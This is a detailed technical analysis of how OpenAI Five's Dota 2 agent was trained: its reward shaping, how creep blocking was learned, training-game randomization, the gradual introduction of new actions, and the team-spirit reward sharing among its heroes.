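| January to April 2019 | One | 9, in 17 to 38 minutes | None |

The agent took longer to win after the change, then became faster again. The comparison is rough because the opponents, heroes and game versions differed, and some human teams surrendered early. One explanation is that the agent kept a habit it had learned under the old rule. Another is that the reward function favored speed anyway, since destroying a tower at minute 5 earned 3.6 times as much as destroying one at minute 30. Comparing the original agent's style with that of Rerun, which never had the extra couriers, could have helped separate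 these explanations, but Berner and colleagues compare the two agents' strength, not their style.

### Insight or quirk?

The finished agent often attacked with low-health heroes when human players would have been more cautious. Berner and colleagues credit it with judging precisely when the risk was worth taking. Part of this advantage came from its inputs. Dotabuff points out that people cannot work out exactly how much health they will have left after an enemy spell, while the agent received precise numbers at every step. The reward function may also have contributed, since dying from full health reduced a hero's reward by 3, while dying with a fifth of its health left reduced it by only about 1.8.

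The agent also used up items and powerful abilities more readily than people, who tend to save them for a better moment. It may have been freer with items because a script automatically bought a replacement whenever a hero used up a healing item or something similar, so the agent didn't have to decide whether the replacement was worth the gold.

OpenAI Five's early buybacks puzzled observers most. Human players usually save buybacks, which are expensive, for critical moments late in the game. Dotabuff reported that against OG, most of the agent's heroes bought back immediately from about level nine, often just to resume collecting gold and experience. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote during the match that the team had often seen this in testing: "the bots buy back, the humans laugh, and then the humans lose."

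Dotabuff thought the buybacks made sense because they protected the team's lead in experience and kept all five heroes available for fights. The even distribution of gold also made them affordable. Player.One (2019) reports Brockman's explanation that the agent generally favored short-term gains. That fits the reward function, because spending gold did not lower a hero's reward and a buyback let the hero start earning again sooner.

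Buyback was scripted until December 2018, and the paper's acknowledgments credit Adam Michalik with a "buyback saving strategy," so people apparently had some say in when heroes kept gold in reserve. When OpenAI first gave the network control of buybacks all at once, it used them worse than the script had, then began adapting its whole strategy to games in which both teams misused them. The developers had to introduce the change gradually to prevent this.

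After the OG match, Irpan wondered whether early buybacks had real value or the bot was "just playing weird." We can't tell from its victories, because a team that wins most fights can win despite some wasteful habits. Self-play only partly removes such habits, since the opponents usually share them and the agent is maximizing shaped reward as well as its chance of winning. A direct test would have matched the agent against a copy that could not buy back early, but OpenAI published no such experiment. Irpan also doubted how much human players could learn from the agent, because strategies that worked with 17 heroes might fail in the full game.

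## Why was creep blocking first trained with its own reward and later learned without it?

In 2017, OpenAI trained a separate model to block creeps for its one-against-one bot, using a reward specifically for blocking. By June 2018, a model for two-against-two games had learned the skill without that reward. These are the project's closest comparison between targeted training and simply training for longer, although nobody planned them as an experiment.

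### What a block achieves

At the start of a game, each side's first wave of creeps walks down the lane until it meets the enemy's. Creeps cannot walk through a hero, so if a hero stands in front of the leading creep, it has to go around. The hero can then step sideways and block it again. Sportskeeda, a gaming site, says that a hero who does this well can slow the wave dramatically.

Slowing the wave changes where the two sides meet. Suppose that both waves walk at speed v from starting points a distance D apart, and that the heroes delay their own waves by d₁ and d₂ seconds. The first hero's creeps then meet the enemy at a distance of

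D/2 − v(d₁ − d₂)/2

from their starting point. Each extra second of delay moves the fight toward the hero's own tower by half the distance a creep walks in a second. If both heroes block equally well, the fight happens in the usual place, only later.

Fragster's *How to Win the Mid Lane in Dota 2* calls a good block of the first wave crucial in the middle lane. The player site DOTAFire explains that a hero is safer and collects more gold and experience when creeps fight near the hero's tower but outside its range.

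### Why ordinary rewards teach it slowly

While a hero is blocking, no creeps die and no gold comes in, so the hero earns almost none of the ordinary rewards. The benefit comes later, through safer last hits. Blocking also takes many small, precise movements. At OpenAI Five's rate of 7.5 decisions a second, a 20-second block would take 150 decisions.

Berner and colleagues write that an agent is generally unlikely to explore a skill thoroughly if it can reach the reward only through a long and very specific series of actions, and any deviation makes things worse. Blocking fits that description only partly, because a clumsy block still delays the wave a little and a hero with no enemy in sight loses little by trying. Small improvements therefore help, but their effect is easily lost among everything else the hero does in the next few minutes.

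OpenAI Five assigned credit to actions with generalized advantage estimation, which made the delay a bigger obstacle than the discount factor alone would suggest. At each step, this method measures how the outcome differed from the value function's prediction by adding the reward received to any change in predicted future reward. It credits an action with the differences that follow, but each difference loses about 5% of its weight for every decision between it and the action. A difference 20 decisions later, or 2.7 seconds, has about 36% of its full weight, and one ten seconds later has about 2%.

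With these settings, a last hit one minute after a block can hardly reinforce the block directly, so the learning signal has to come through the value function. Once the value function has learned that creeps near the hero's own tower usually lead to more reward, its prediction can rise while the hero is still blocking, and the movements that slowed the wave get credit within seconds.

This suggests that an agent has to learn to use a favorable lane before it can learn to create one. That would help explain why a long training run might discover blocking when shorter ones had not, but OpenAI published no measurements to confirm it.

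Self-play also helps less than usual with creep blocking, because no opponent is there to punish a bad block immediately. OpenAI said in 2017 that it trained the block separately because it "happens before the opponent appears." The opponent's absence makes the skill easy to practice in isolation, with only a hero, some creeps and a reward for slowing them. OpenAI does not report first trying and failing to teach blocking through the ordinary rewards, so the 2017 case does not show that a special reward was necessary.

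### The block for the one-against-one bot

The first creep-block model started from recordings of human games. In July 2017, Greg Brockman began working on behavioral cloning, which trains a network to predict what a human player would do in a given situation. In Y Combinator's podcast interview *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* (2017), Brockman recalls that the early clone sometimes zigzagged as if blocking even when there were no creeps around.

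After about a month, the clone could block fairly reliably. Brockman's colleague Jie Tang then used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for the result instead of its resemblance to a human player. Brockman called the outcome the best creep block anyone had seen. But he later acknowledged in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that Tang soon got better results without the cloned network. Apparently, the model could learn from the targeted reward without starting from human examples.

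These details qualify OpenAI's 2018 claim that its one-against-one bot had learned "entirely from self-play" and did not start from human replays. At least one version of the bot's creep-block model did start from human replays. The model also learned from a reward for blocking, which did not require it to play against a copy of itself. It is unclear whether the version that played Dendi in August 2017 still descended from the clone.

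OpenAI called the reward a "creep block" reward and did not publish a formula. One simple version would reward the hero at every step according to how far the leading creep had fallen behind its normal position. The model would then receive a reward for each successful sidestep almost immediately, without having to wait for the fight.

The only published figure for the creep-block model's contribution comes from the week of The International. After the matches against Arteezy on August 9, the team installed an updated version of the model, which raised the bot's TrueSkill rating by one point. Further training before the next day's match against Sumail added two more. If the scale had the same spacing as the later five-hero scale, a one-point advantage would mean winning about 54% of games. The one-point gain doesn't show what the skill itself was worth, because it compares two versions of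 the block and OpenAI did not report how much worse the bot would have been without one.

### The model left running over a vacation

The second case appears in a list of surprising findings in OpenAI's June 2018 announcement of OpenAI Five. A team member went on vacation and left a two-against-two model training to see how much further it would improve. The model learned to creep block "without any special guidance or reward." OpenAI presented this as evidence that an agent could learn the skill from scratch.

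Brooke Chan, a member of the technical staff, co-wrote the announcement and also spoke to the press. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* reported that researchers had needed to teach the 2017 bot strategies such as creep blocking, while "the new bots" had learned it on their own. That claim is in the reporter's words, and the quotation from Chan that follows is about strategies learned through self-play in general, with trading territory with the opponent as the example. The article also seems to credit the five-hero agent with a discovery that OpenAI attributes to the two-against-two model. The article is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI Five itself blocked creeps, and it does not independently confirm the vacation story.

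OpenAI's own account is enough to support a limited conclusion, because the team knew which rewards it had programmed. A single run that learned creep blocking without a reward for it shows that this is possible. Together with the 2017 case, that run suggests that a targeted reward can teach a skill early that agents may also learn without the reward if they train for longer.

OpenAI did not give the length of the run in which the model learned creep blocking without a specific reward, publish a curve showing when blocking appeared, or say how many similar runs had failed to learn it. Experiments in the one-against-one project typically lasted up to two weeks, according to Brockman, so a run that continued through a vacation was not necessarily much longer. OpenAI also did not measure how well the model blocked, so it may have been better or much worse at it than the specialized model from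 2017.

Other differences between the two projects may have mattered as much as training time:

- With two heroes on each side, one can block while the other does something else, and both can benefit from the result.
- The team had nearly another year to improve its training system and fix bugs.
- OpenAI had trained the 2017 bot in games that randomly varied units' health, speed and starting level. If the two-against-two model trained this way too, it would sometimes have controlled an unusually fast hero, which should make blocking easier to discover.

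The last of these would count as help, even if nobody intended it for blocking. OpenAI's phrase "special guidance" allows for general training measures of this kind.

### Unrewarded by name, but probably not unrewarded

The two-against-two model in the vacation story presumably still trained with other intermediate rewards. OpenAI said only that there was no special reward for creep blocking, not that it had turned the others off. The story therefore doesn't show that an agent can learn to block solely because blocking wins games.

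The list that dfarhi posted the following month shows how such a reward could favor blocking without a term for it. A last hit on a common melee creep was worth about 0.37, counting the gold and the last-hit bonus but not the experience. If a good block lets one hero land an extra last hit and makes an enemy hero miss one, the first hero gains 0.37. The average reward of the two enemies falls by about 0.19, and each hero on the blocking team gains that amount because the reward function subtracts the enemy average. The team's total gain is about 0.74. Avoiding damage would add more, since the function also rewarded health. The time weighting also helped, since these gains come early in the game.

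Learning to block creeps would be much harder if winning were the only reward. In the opening minutes, discounting makes a distant win worth little. Even with a longer horizon, a single block would change the chance of winning only slightly, so an agent would need a great many games to detect its effect.

The known cases therefore cover only two of the three possibilities:

| What the reward paid for | Did an agent learn to block? |
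|---|---|
| Blocking itself | Yes, the separate model in 2017 |
| Gold, health and other events, but not blocking | Yes, the two-against-two model, if it used the usual rewards |
| Winning or losing only | Not reported |

OpenAI trained some agents that were rewarded only for winning, but its accounts do not mention whether those agents blocked creeps. Berner and colleagues observed that their five-hero win-only agent seemed to play the beginning of the game less effectively than the later fights. One would expect weaker early play if skills like blocking depended on the intermediate rewards, but the observation covers the whole opening rather than blocking alone.

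The two-against-two model's blocking still counts as emergent, but people who knew the game had probably already chosen to reward the gold and safety that make blocking useful. The model had to discover that slowing its creeps helped it earn those rewards, which is a smaller achievement than discovering that gold and safety matter.

### What the targeted route cost

The 2017 approach made sense for a team with a tournament a few weeks away. It gave an immediate reward for a skill whose benefit comes later, and the team did not have to wait to see whether self-play would find the skill. But engineers had to build and train a second model, while the vacation run mainly used computing time.

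It also required the bot to switch from one policy to another during a game. The second policy then starts from a position that the first created, and it may play badly if it rarely saw such positions in training. OpenAI did not describe how it handled the switch after the creep block, but the team worried about a similar one. Before the Arteezy matches, it combined two versions of the bot, one for the first wave and one for the rest of the game, and used a timer to switch between them. OpenAI researcher Szymon Sidor told Y Combinator about standing beside the professional and watching that timer, ready to distract the player if the bot did something silly. Sidor thought afterward that the precaution had probably been unnecessary.

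Separate training can also teach the wrong priorities. A model rewarded only for slowing creeps has no reason to stop when the hero could do something more useful. A single policy that learns to block from rewards for gold, health and victory can weigh blocking against those alternatives, because they all affect the same total reward. This drawback was probably minor for a one-against-one bot, whose opening was fairly predictable, but it would matter more in a five-hero game, where a hero might be needed in another lane.

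Finally, developers can only reward a skill directly if they already know about it. They could do this for creep blocking because it was a standard human technique, but not for a skill they didn't know about, such as the same bot's habit of casting spells out of the opponent's sight.

Even when designers know a skill, they may misjudge whether an agent needs help learning it. In an April 2019 Reddit Q&A, an OpenAI team member posting as FakePsyho said that many problems the team had expected to be extremely hard turned out not to be. FakePsyho's best example was moving heroes around the map early in the game, which the agent learned even though it meant an immediate loss of reward. FakePsyho also said that placing wards, items that reveal part of the map, had gone much worse than expected.

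## What did the designers change in the training games when reward was not enough?

OpenAI's designers changed what the agent encountered in training. They made the monster Roshan weaker in some games, assigned heroes to random lanes, and varied the strength, heroes and items of both teams. When they gave the network control of a new action, they tried to introduce it in a small share of games first. The 2017 creep-block reward had rewarded a skill directly, but most of these later measures left the rewards unchanged and put the agent in situations where it could learn from them.

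### Why a reward needs experience

PPO adjusts the probability of actions that the agent has taken. If an event has a reward weight of w and happens once in a fraction p of training games, it adds w × p to the average reward per game. When p is zero, the agent receives the same rewards whatever w is, so raising the weight doesn't affect what it learns.

The agent picks its actions at random, so it discovers some events by chance. OpenAI encouraged this with an entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that favors spreading probability over more actions. Berner and colleagues compared several sizes of bonus in early training and found their default worked best. The agent learned more slowly without a bonus, and it played far worse with a much larger one because its actions were too random.

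This kind of randomness rarely produces a long maneuver. Suppose a maneuver takes 20 seconds, or 150 decisions, and a hero has a 90% chance of choosing correctly each time. The chance of making all 150 decisions correctly is about one in seven million. Many maneuvers tolerate some mistakes, but one that needs several heroes to cooperate can be even harder to produce by chance.

Berner and colleagues also varied the training games to make the agent less likely to settle into a local optimum, and to expose it to a wide variety of situations before it faced human players. A local optimum is a way of playing that every small change makes worse, even though a very different way would be better. An agent is more likely to settle into one in a repetitive environment.

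### Making Roshan weak enough to kill

Killing Roshan gives a team the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once. Early in training, the agent's heroes were far too weak to kill Roshan. Berner and colleagues write that by the time the heroes were strong enough, they would already have learned never to approach him.

The reward weights show why this lesson would be hard to unlearn. In the final reward function, the Aegis gave each hero 5, while a hero that went from full health to death lost 3. Suppose that a team either kills Roshan without losses, with probability q, or loses all five heroes. Leaving aside the gold and experience for the kill, an attempt gains reward on average only if

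5q − 3(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 37.5%. Below that, training makes the heroes less likely to try again, and they get less practice.

A larger reward for the Aegis would be a poor solution. For a team that succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the weight would have to be about 300 to make trying worthwhile. Once the team had learned to kill Roshan reliably, that reward would be far larger than the 5 for winning the game, even after the time weighting had reduced it.

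OpenAI set Roshan's health at random in each training game, between zero and the full value. A weak team could then sometimes kill it with a few hits and learn what the Aegis was good for. The final network received this health value as an input, so it could learn to attack a weak Roshan without learning to attack one at full strength. As the heroes improved, they could kill a slightly healthier Roshan, and games with intermediate values let them practice.

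The randomization may have come before the reward for the Aegis. In July 2018, OpenAI announced that the agent could deal with Roshan and credited "new features and randomizations." The list of rewards that dfarhi posted that month still had no term for the Aegis. If the list was complete, the agent first learned to kill Roshan for the gold, the experience and the advantage in later fights.

Synced reports that the agent was at first reluctant to fight Roshan, but this change made it spend too much time checking Roshan's health and try to kill Roshan at every opportunity. These checks made sense in training, where Roshan might be nearly dead, but not in a real match, where Roshan always started at full health. The agent should not have needed them once it received the setting as an input, but OpenAI does not say when it added that input.

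In the April 2019 Reddit Q&A, a team member posting as suchenzang also said that randomizing Roshan's health had made it easier for the agent to discover the value of killing Roshan. The explanation is convincing, and the agent's behavior changed in the expected direction. But OpenAI published no experiment in which Roshan kept its full health throughout training, so we don't know whether the agent would have learned to kill it anyway in a larger or longer run.

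### Five heroes in one lane

Some time before June 2018, the team noticed that its agents tended to keep all five heroes together in a single lane and fight any opponents they met. Berner and colleagues call this a large local minimum, meaning a local optimum. It brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because the heroes gave up the resources in the other two lanes.

An agent could get stuck there. In self-play the opponents also stayed together, so if one hero left the group, the other four would have to fight five enemies. The hero that left could collect gold from an empty lane, but only if it had learned to survive and land last hits alone, which it had little chance to practice. Splitting up would probably help only after several heroes had learned to play separately.

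To fix this, OpenAI assigned each hero a random subset of the three lanes at the start of every training game. A hero that left its lanes lost 0.15 in reward per second, until the rule ended at a random time. A minute in the wrong lane therefore reduced its reward by 9, as much as dying from full health three times.

The penalty only had to keep the heroes apart long enough for the agent to learn, from the ordinary rewards for gold and experience, why splitting up was useful. The network received the lane assignments of all five heroes as inputs, so it could learn different behavior for different assignments. In real matches, as dfarhi explains, OpenAI allowed every hero in every lane, and the agent could choose among the arrangements it had practiced.

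Berner and colleagues later trained an agent without lane assignments, found that the assignments had "provided little benefit," and concluded that they may not have been necessary.

This result is a reason for caution about the other measures. The team had seen a real problem, explained it plausibly and chosen a sensible remedy. Without the ablation, lane assignments would probably have been credited with the agent's later ability to spread out across the map. The team's case for randomizing Roshan's health relies on the same kind of reasoning, without such a test. In the Q&A, suchenzang acknowledged that the team had made many decisions without being sure that they helped the agent learn.

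The original problem may also have disappeared for other reasons. According to OpenAI, the training run behind the June 2018 agent began with a discount factor of 0.998, or a horizon of about 67 seconds. The ablation used a horizon of 180 seconds. A longer horizon gives more weight to the resources a team loses by staying in one lane, so it should weaken this trap. The ablation also used a larger network, and by then OpenAI had fixed a number of bugs.

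Lane assignments may still have mattered, because this ablation, like most of OpenAI's, covered only early training. An agent that never split up could also have earned a good TrueSkill rating if the reference agents played badly against a group of five. A professional team might have punished constant grouping much more severely. Berner and colleagues do not say whether the heroes in the run without assignments stayed together.

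It is also unclear how difficult the escape was. A participant in the Q&A asked how an agent that learns in small steps could make a big jump in strategy, such as from attacking as a group of five to splitting up. Suchenzang replied that nobody could say how far apart two such strategies are in the network's parameters. They look very different on the map, but a fairly small change to the network might be enough to switch between them.

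### Varying units, heroes and items

OpenAI began varying its training games long before it had a five-hero agent. According to OpenAI, its first reinforcement learning result in Dota came on March 1, 2017, in an exercise called kiting, in which a hero attacks an opponent while staying out of its reach. The agent trained against an opponent that followed hand-written rules. It could defeat bots, but humans confused it. Raiman told Synced that people didn't move along the paths the agent had learned to predict.

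The team randomly changed the units' health, speed and starting level during training. Heroes sometimes moved unusually fast or slowly, or briefly could not walk. The agent then began to beat humans. When a test player later kept beating the one-on-one bot, the team increased the variation, and that player started to lose.

Against an opponent that always moves the same way at the same speed, an agent can succeed by learning fixed timings. If the speed changes from game to game, the agent has to react to where the opponent is, which also works against a person. In both cases, OpenAI compares results before and after the change, without a second agent that trained equally long in unvaried games, so some of the improvement may have come from extra training. Seeing improvement in both cases makes coincidence less likely.

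OpenAI Five inherited these variations. Heroes started with slightly different amounts of experience and gold, and their armor, speed, healing rate and other attributes also varied. This should also have helped the agent explore, since an unusually strong hero can survive an attack that would kill a normal one, letting the agent discover what the attack achieves.

The designers also varied the heroes. In early June 2018, both teams always used the same five. In the final version, the training program drew two random teams from a pool of 17, which allows 4,900,896 matchups. Berner and colleagues consider this necessary for playing against humans, who could choose any of these heroes. They suspect it also kept the agent from settling too early on one way of playing, but they did not test this separately.

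Berner and colleagues tested how much a larger hero pool slows learning. In early training, an agent with 80 heroes took only about 20% longer to reach a given rating than one with 17, although the evaluation games used only five heroes. They therefore hypothesized that a full-scale run with the larger pool would take about 20% longer.

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it tried to expand the hero pool during the main run. It spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and the new ones reached roughly the level of the top 5% of players. OpenAI reported in April 2019 that they were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match against OG. This differs from adding heroes at the start of training, because the new heroes had to catch up with others that the agent had already played for months. Still, the effect of extra heroes in the first week of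 training was a poor guide to how long it would take to bring new ones up to professional level, and the lane ablation covers the same early stage.

The clearest example involving items is the one-against-one bot's loss to Pajkatt in 2017. OpenAI had approved a few dozen item lists for training, and none included an early magic wand. Brockman told Y Combinator that the bot was very good at calculating who would win a fight but had never had a chance to learn what an early wand could do. Pajkatt saved up more wand charges than the bot had ever seen, lured it into a fight and used them to heal.

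The reward function already discouraged this, since the bot lost reward when it lost health or lost the game. The team needed only training games in which the bot sometimes used a wand and sometimes faced one, not a new reward for taking the wand into account.

This remedy works only for gaps that the designers know about, and visitors to The International soon found others. For OpenAI Five, the training program therefore added, removed and swapped items at random instead of waiting for a human to reveal each missing combination. Berner and colleagues note that a random set of items is usually worse than a carefully chosen one, so the unfamiliar sets the agent practiced against were mostly weak. The agent still coped well with the variety of items that human opponents bought.

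### Introducing new actions gradually

Giving new actions to an already strong agent created a similar problem. When OpenAI first let the network control buybacks in every training game at once, its poor decisions disrupted the rest of its strategy, and its overall skill fell significantly. Berner and colleagues think it would probably have recovered, but perhaps only by repeating a large amount of training.

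On the successful attempt, the team slowly increased the share of games in which the network controlled buybacks, from none to all. In the remaining games, a script still controlled them, so the agent kept practicing its existing strategy under familiar conditions. If the agent's TrueSkill rating fell, the team went back and tried again at a slower pace. OpenAI used the same method for other changes where it could, though the agent adapted smoothly to some new versions of Dota without it.

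An agent may also give up on a new action altogether. Suppose an action gains 10 units of reward in one situation out of 50 and loses 1 in each of the others. An agent that uses it indiscriminately loses 0.78 per use on average, so training makes the action less likely everywhere. If its probability falls to one in a thousand before the agent learns to recognize the right situation, the agent will use it correctly only once in a thousand opportunities. Berner and colleagues occasionally saw this kind of instability even when they added actions gradually. The agent could quickly learn never to use the new action, and then fail to learn, or even unlearn, other parts of the game that depended on it.

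Sometimes the agent used a new action, but badly. When OpenAI introduced wards, the network used the same output to decide where to walk and where to place a ward. It often placed wards in the direction the hero seemed to be heading. OpenAI suspected that the output had specialized in movement, which is far more common, and split it into two copies that could develop separately. More practice with wards might not have helped much while movement dominated the shared output.

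Giving the network more control did not always help. Before the OG match, OpenAI let it decide which items to keep ready for use and which to leave in the backpack. It learned to do this reasonably well but no better than the script it replaced, suchenzang said in nadipity's Q&A. Training had also become unstable in the preceding weeks, and the team suspected that newly added actions and parameters were the cause. The team went back to an earlier version of the agent and to the script.

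The timing of a change could also matter. Five months into the original run, OpenAI added the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that drops when its owner dies and that either team can then pick up, and reported no harm. In Rerun, the item was available from the start, and the agent's rating fell as its heroes began to use it. When Berner and colleagues repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising. They suspect that rewards became too unpredictable for the value function when such a valuable item could change hands, and that the original agent avoided the problem because its heroes already shared their rewards fully when the item was added.

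## How were five separately rewarded heroes trained to act as a team?

OpenAI used a single number, team spirit, to set how much each hero received of its team's average reward instead of its own. At the start of training, each hero kept most of the reward it earned. By the time OpenAI added the Divine Rapier, the five heroes shared all their rewards equally.

If each hero receives only the rewards for its own gold, kills and deaths, training discourages it from giving up anything for a teammate. If the heroes split all rewards equally, a hero that lands a last hit receives only a fifth of the reward, mixed with a fifth of whatever its four teammates gained or lost at the same moment. Training then takes more games because it is harder to tell whose actions earned the reward.

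### The formula

Each hero's reward is

reward = (1 − t) × own reward + t × team average

where t is team spirit, a number from 0 to 1.

Suppose a hero with almost no health left dies so that a teammate can collect 300 gold. The death subtracts 1 from the team's total reward and the gold adds 1.8, for a net gain of 0.8, or an average of 0.16 per hero.

| Team spirit | Hero that dies | Teammate that gets the gold | Each of the other three |
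|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | +1.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.65 | +1.31 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | −0.07 | +0.49 | +0.13 |
| 1 | +0.16 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

The five heroes' rewards total 0.8 in every row, but PPO evaluates each hero's actions by that hero's own reward, so the division determines whether training makes the sacrifice more or less likely. In this example, the dying hero receives a positive reward only if team spirit is above about 0.86. Using the same network for all five heroes does not remove the problem, because at a team spirit of 0 the network still learns from the dying hero's experience that the death was a mistake.

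The example leaves out some penalties. A hero that fell from full health to death would lose 3 points of reward, more than the 300 gold brings in. The enemy would also earn gold and experience for the kill, which the reward function subtracts from the reward of every hero on the team. A real sacrifice therefore has to achieve more than this one to be worthwhile.

Even with team spirit at 0, the heroes were not entirely selfish, because each received the full reward for towers, barracks and winning. Team spirit leaves these rewards unchanged but divides the reward for gold among the heroes, so raising it also gave a hero more reason to leave a lane full of creeps and join an attack.

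### Why OpenAI didn't start at 1

In the July 2018 note, dfarhi explains that OpenAI at first rewarded heroes mainly for their own actions so that they could "more easily learn the correlations." Berner and colleagues write that low team spirit reduces the variance of adjustments to the network early in training and gives heroes clearer feedback on their individual fighting skills.

In a simple model of the trade-off, a hero benefits from giving something up only if its teammates' combined gain is more than 5/t − 4 times its loss. The noise estimate assumes that the five heroes' own rewards vary independently and by equal amounts. The last column shows how much more data is then needed to measure the effect of one hero's action with the same precision.

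| Team spirit | Gain to teammates needed per unit lost | Data needed, compared with 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain is enough | 1 |
| 0.3 | 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

In this model, raising the level of sharing from 0 to 0.5 makes many sacrifices worthwhile and adds only 11% to the data needed. Most of the added noise comes from the last step, from 0.8 to 1. The exact figures are unreliable because the model treats heroes' rewards as independent, whereas heroes that fight together often gain or lose together.

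An ablation by Berner and colleagues, which trained agents with different fixed levels of team spirit, roughly fits this picture. Up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, the agent with a team spirit of 0 learned fastest. At ratings of 150 and 175, a team spirit of 0.5 was best. Like most of OpenAI's ablations, this one covered only early training.

Berner and colleagues hypothesize that a team spirit of 1 would be best late in training, because they ultimately wanted to optimize the team's success. They did not test this.

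### The schedules

OpenAI raised team spirit in every major run, but its accounts give different numbers:

| Agent | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 agent, as described by OpenAI | 0 | 1 |
| The experiment under way in July 2018, as described by dfarhi | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| OpenAI Five, as described by Berner and colleagues | 0.3 | 1 |
| Rerun, as described by Berner and colleagues | 0.3 | 0.8 |

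The July note probably describes the early part of the run that produced the final OpenAI Five, so 0.2 and 0.3 may both refer to the same starting value. The difference matters little because a hero keeps most of its own reward at either value.

Rerun's schedule is the best documented. Team spirit stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, until the agent's rating reached 210, and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. A week after the increase began, the rating was 232, but it had already been climbing, and OpenAI had no comparison run in which team spirit stayed at 0.3. Berner and colleagues call the schedule "far from optimized," and if 0.5 works better from a rating of about 150, as the ablation suggests, OpenAI could have raised team spirit sooner.

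OpenAI had planned to raise Rerun's team spirit to 1 as well, but Rerun overtook OpenAI Five before then. Rerun's heroes still gave extra weight to their individual rewards when they won over 98% of their games against OpenAI Five, whose heroes shared rewards fully. Full sharing was evidently not necessary to reach that level, although it might have made Rerun stronger still.

OpenAI also briefly tried choosing team spirit at random from four values for each training game and giving the network the chosen value as an input. The researchers hoped the agent would explore both very selfish and very selfless styles of play. They soon decided this wasn't helping and fixed the input at one value, which left 128 useless parameters in the network.

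### The Divine Rapier

Berner and colleagues suggest that full sharing also explains why the Divine Rapier set off a decline in Rerun but not in the original agent.

To see how sharing could have helped, suppose a Rapier brings its holder an extra reward of X. If the holder dies and a teammate picks up the item, the team's total reward stays the same, but the old holder loses (1 − t)X. This loss is 0.7X when t is 0.3, Rerun's starting value, and zero when t is 1. With full sharing, the value function doesn't have to predict which teammate will end up with the item.

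The agent still has to predict whether an enemy will get the Rapier. If an enemy picks it up and earns X with it, the old holder's reward falls by 0.96X at a team spirit of 0.3 and by 0.4X at a team spirit of 1. The loss for each of its four teammates grows from 0.26X to 0.4X. Sharing rewards spreads this risk across the team but doesn't remove it, so sharing can explain only part of the difference between the two runs.

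The original agent had also trained for five months before OpenAI added the Rapier, so its value function may have been good enough to handle an unusual item. OpenAI could have distinguished between the two explanations by starting a new run with the Rapier available and team spirit at 1, but it reports only a repeat of Rerun without the Rapier.

### How much of the teamwork was taught?

OpenAI reported that the commentator Blitz, who played against the June 2018 agent, called its teamwork "overwhelming" and said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy." The reward formula directly encouraged selflessness but did not specify what a selfless player does.

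The reward function had no term for healing a teammate, but sharing rewards could still encourage it. If a hero uses a fifth of its mana to restore a teammate from half to full health, the healer loses 0.15 in reward and the teammate gains 0.56, before any sharing. The healer has a net loss at a team spirit of 0 but a net gain above about 0.65, where training can make the spell more likely. Sharing can also encourage heroes to give up gold, protect a stronger teammate or distract an enemy. The designers didn't have to list these actions, but the heroes still had to discover when each was useful.

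The network's design let the heroes share some information. Before the LSTM, the final version compared the first quarter of each hero's processed observations and passed the highest value in each position to all five copies of the network. The heroes' observations differed in only a few ways, including the nearby terrain and each hero's previous action, and this pooling let every copy respond to those differences. Because the pooling came before the LSTM, which carries the network's memory, heroes could not use it to share plans or anything else their LSTMs had retained. Berner and colleagues did not test whether the heroes needed the extra information.

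The heroes also trained with unusually predictable teammates, because all five used the same policy and would respond to a situation in much the same way. A team trained this way can develop conventions that work only among its own members.

Games alongside humans tested whether the heroes had learned to act as a team. In April 2019, OpenAI quoted the commentator Sheever as saying of an AI teammate, "my Viper gave his life for me at some point." A team spirit of 1 would encourage that kind of sacrifice. But the agent also often attacked with low-health heroes to gain an advantage for its side, so this one death could have been either a sacrifice for Sheever or an attack of that kind.

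The agent had already spent ten months cooperating with four teammates to beat the other team, and that goal stayed the same, so OpenAI overstated the change when it expressed surprise at how easily it had "turned a competitive AI into a cooperative one." The difference on a mixed team was that a teammate might do something the agent's own policy would not. The agent evidently tolerated this to some degree, but OpenAI published no win rates for mixed teams, so it is unclear how much worse they were than five copies of the agent.

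### Shared and individual rewards in later experiments

OpenAI never reported training a strong agent with low team spirit throughout, so its results do not show how much the final teamwork depended on sharing rewards. More recent experiments with smaller teams make this comparison directly.

The closest parallel is an experiment in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026). It used a layout of the cooking game Overcooked in which a counter separates two chefs, and one has to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. Each chef received half the reward for delivering a correct soup, and steps such as putting an ingredient in the pot earned extra rewards. When the chefs shared these extra rewards equally, they earned an average of 65.6 points per game, or about three soups. When each extra reward went only to the chef that performed the step,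 they averaged 0.4 points.

The total reward for each step was the same in both cases. The chefs shared a network, as OpenAI Five's heroes did, but this did not make them cooperate.

In a second test, Urgun and Gungor started with an improved reward that gave the cook 4.5 points for adding an ingredient and the supplier 1.5, the same split as a team spirit of 0.5. When they moved all 6 points to the cook, useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game, and the score again fell to 0.4. Sharing the delivery reward equally between the chefs was not enough to keep the supplier working. Every hero in Dota 2 also received the full reward for winning, but the Overcooked layout depends much more on cooperation, because the cook cannot make soup without the supplier, while a selfish hero can still collect gold and win fights.

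Whether a team needs a shared reward depends on the task, as Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found in *s3* with teams of four small language models. In one task, each model knew a different number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each model was rewarded only for its own list. With individual rewards, sending a number helped only the sender's teammates, so the models increasingly waited to read the others' messages first, and many eventually sent nothing.

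In the second task, the team searched a maze that any member could solve alone. Individual and shared rewards gave similar results, because teammates' reports helped each model find the exit itself. Jha and colleagues trained only one team for each condition, but the models' messages support this explanation. Dota 2 contains both kinds of situation. A hero rewarded for its own gold gains from joining a winning fight, but not from dying so that a teammate can escape.

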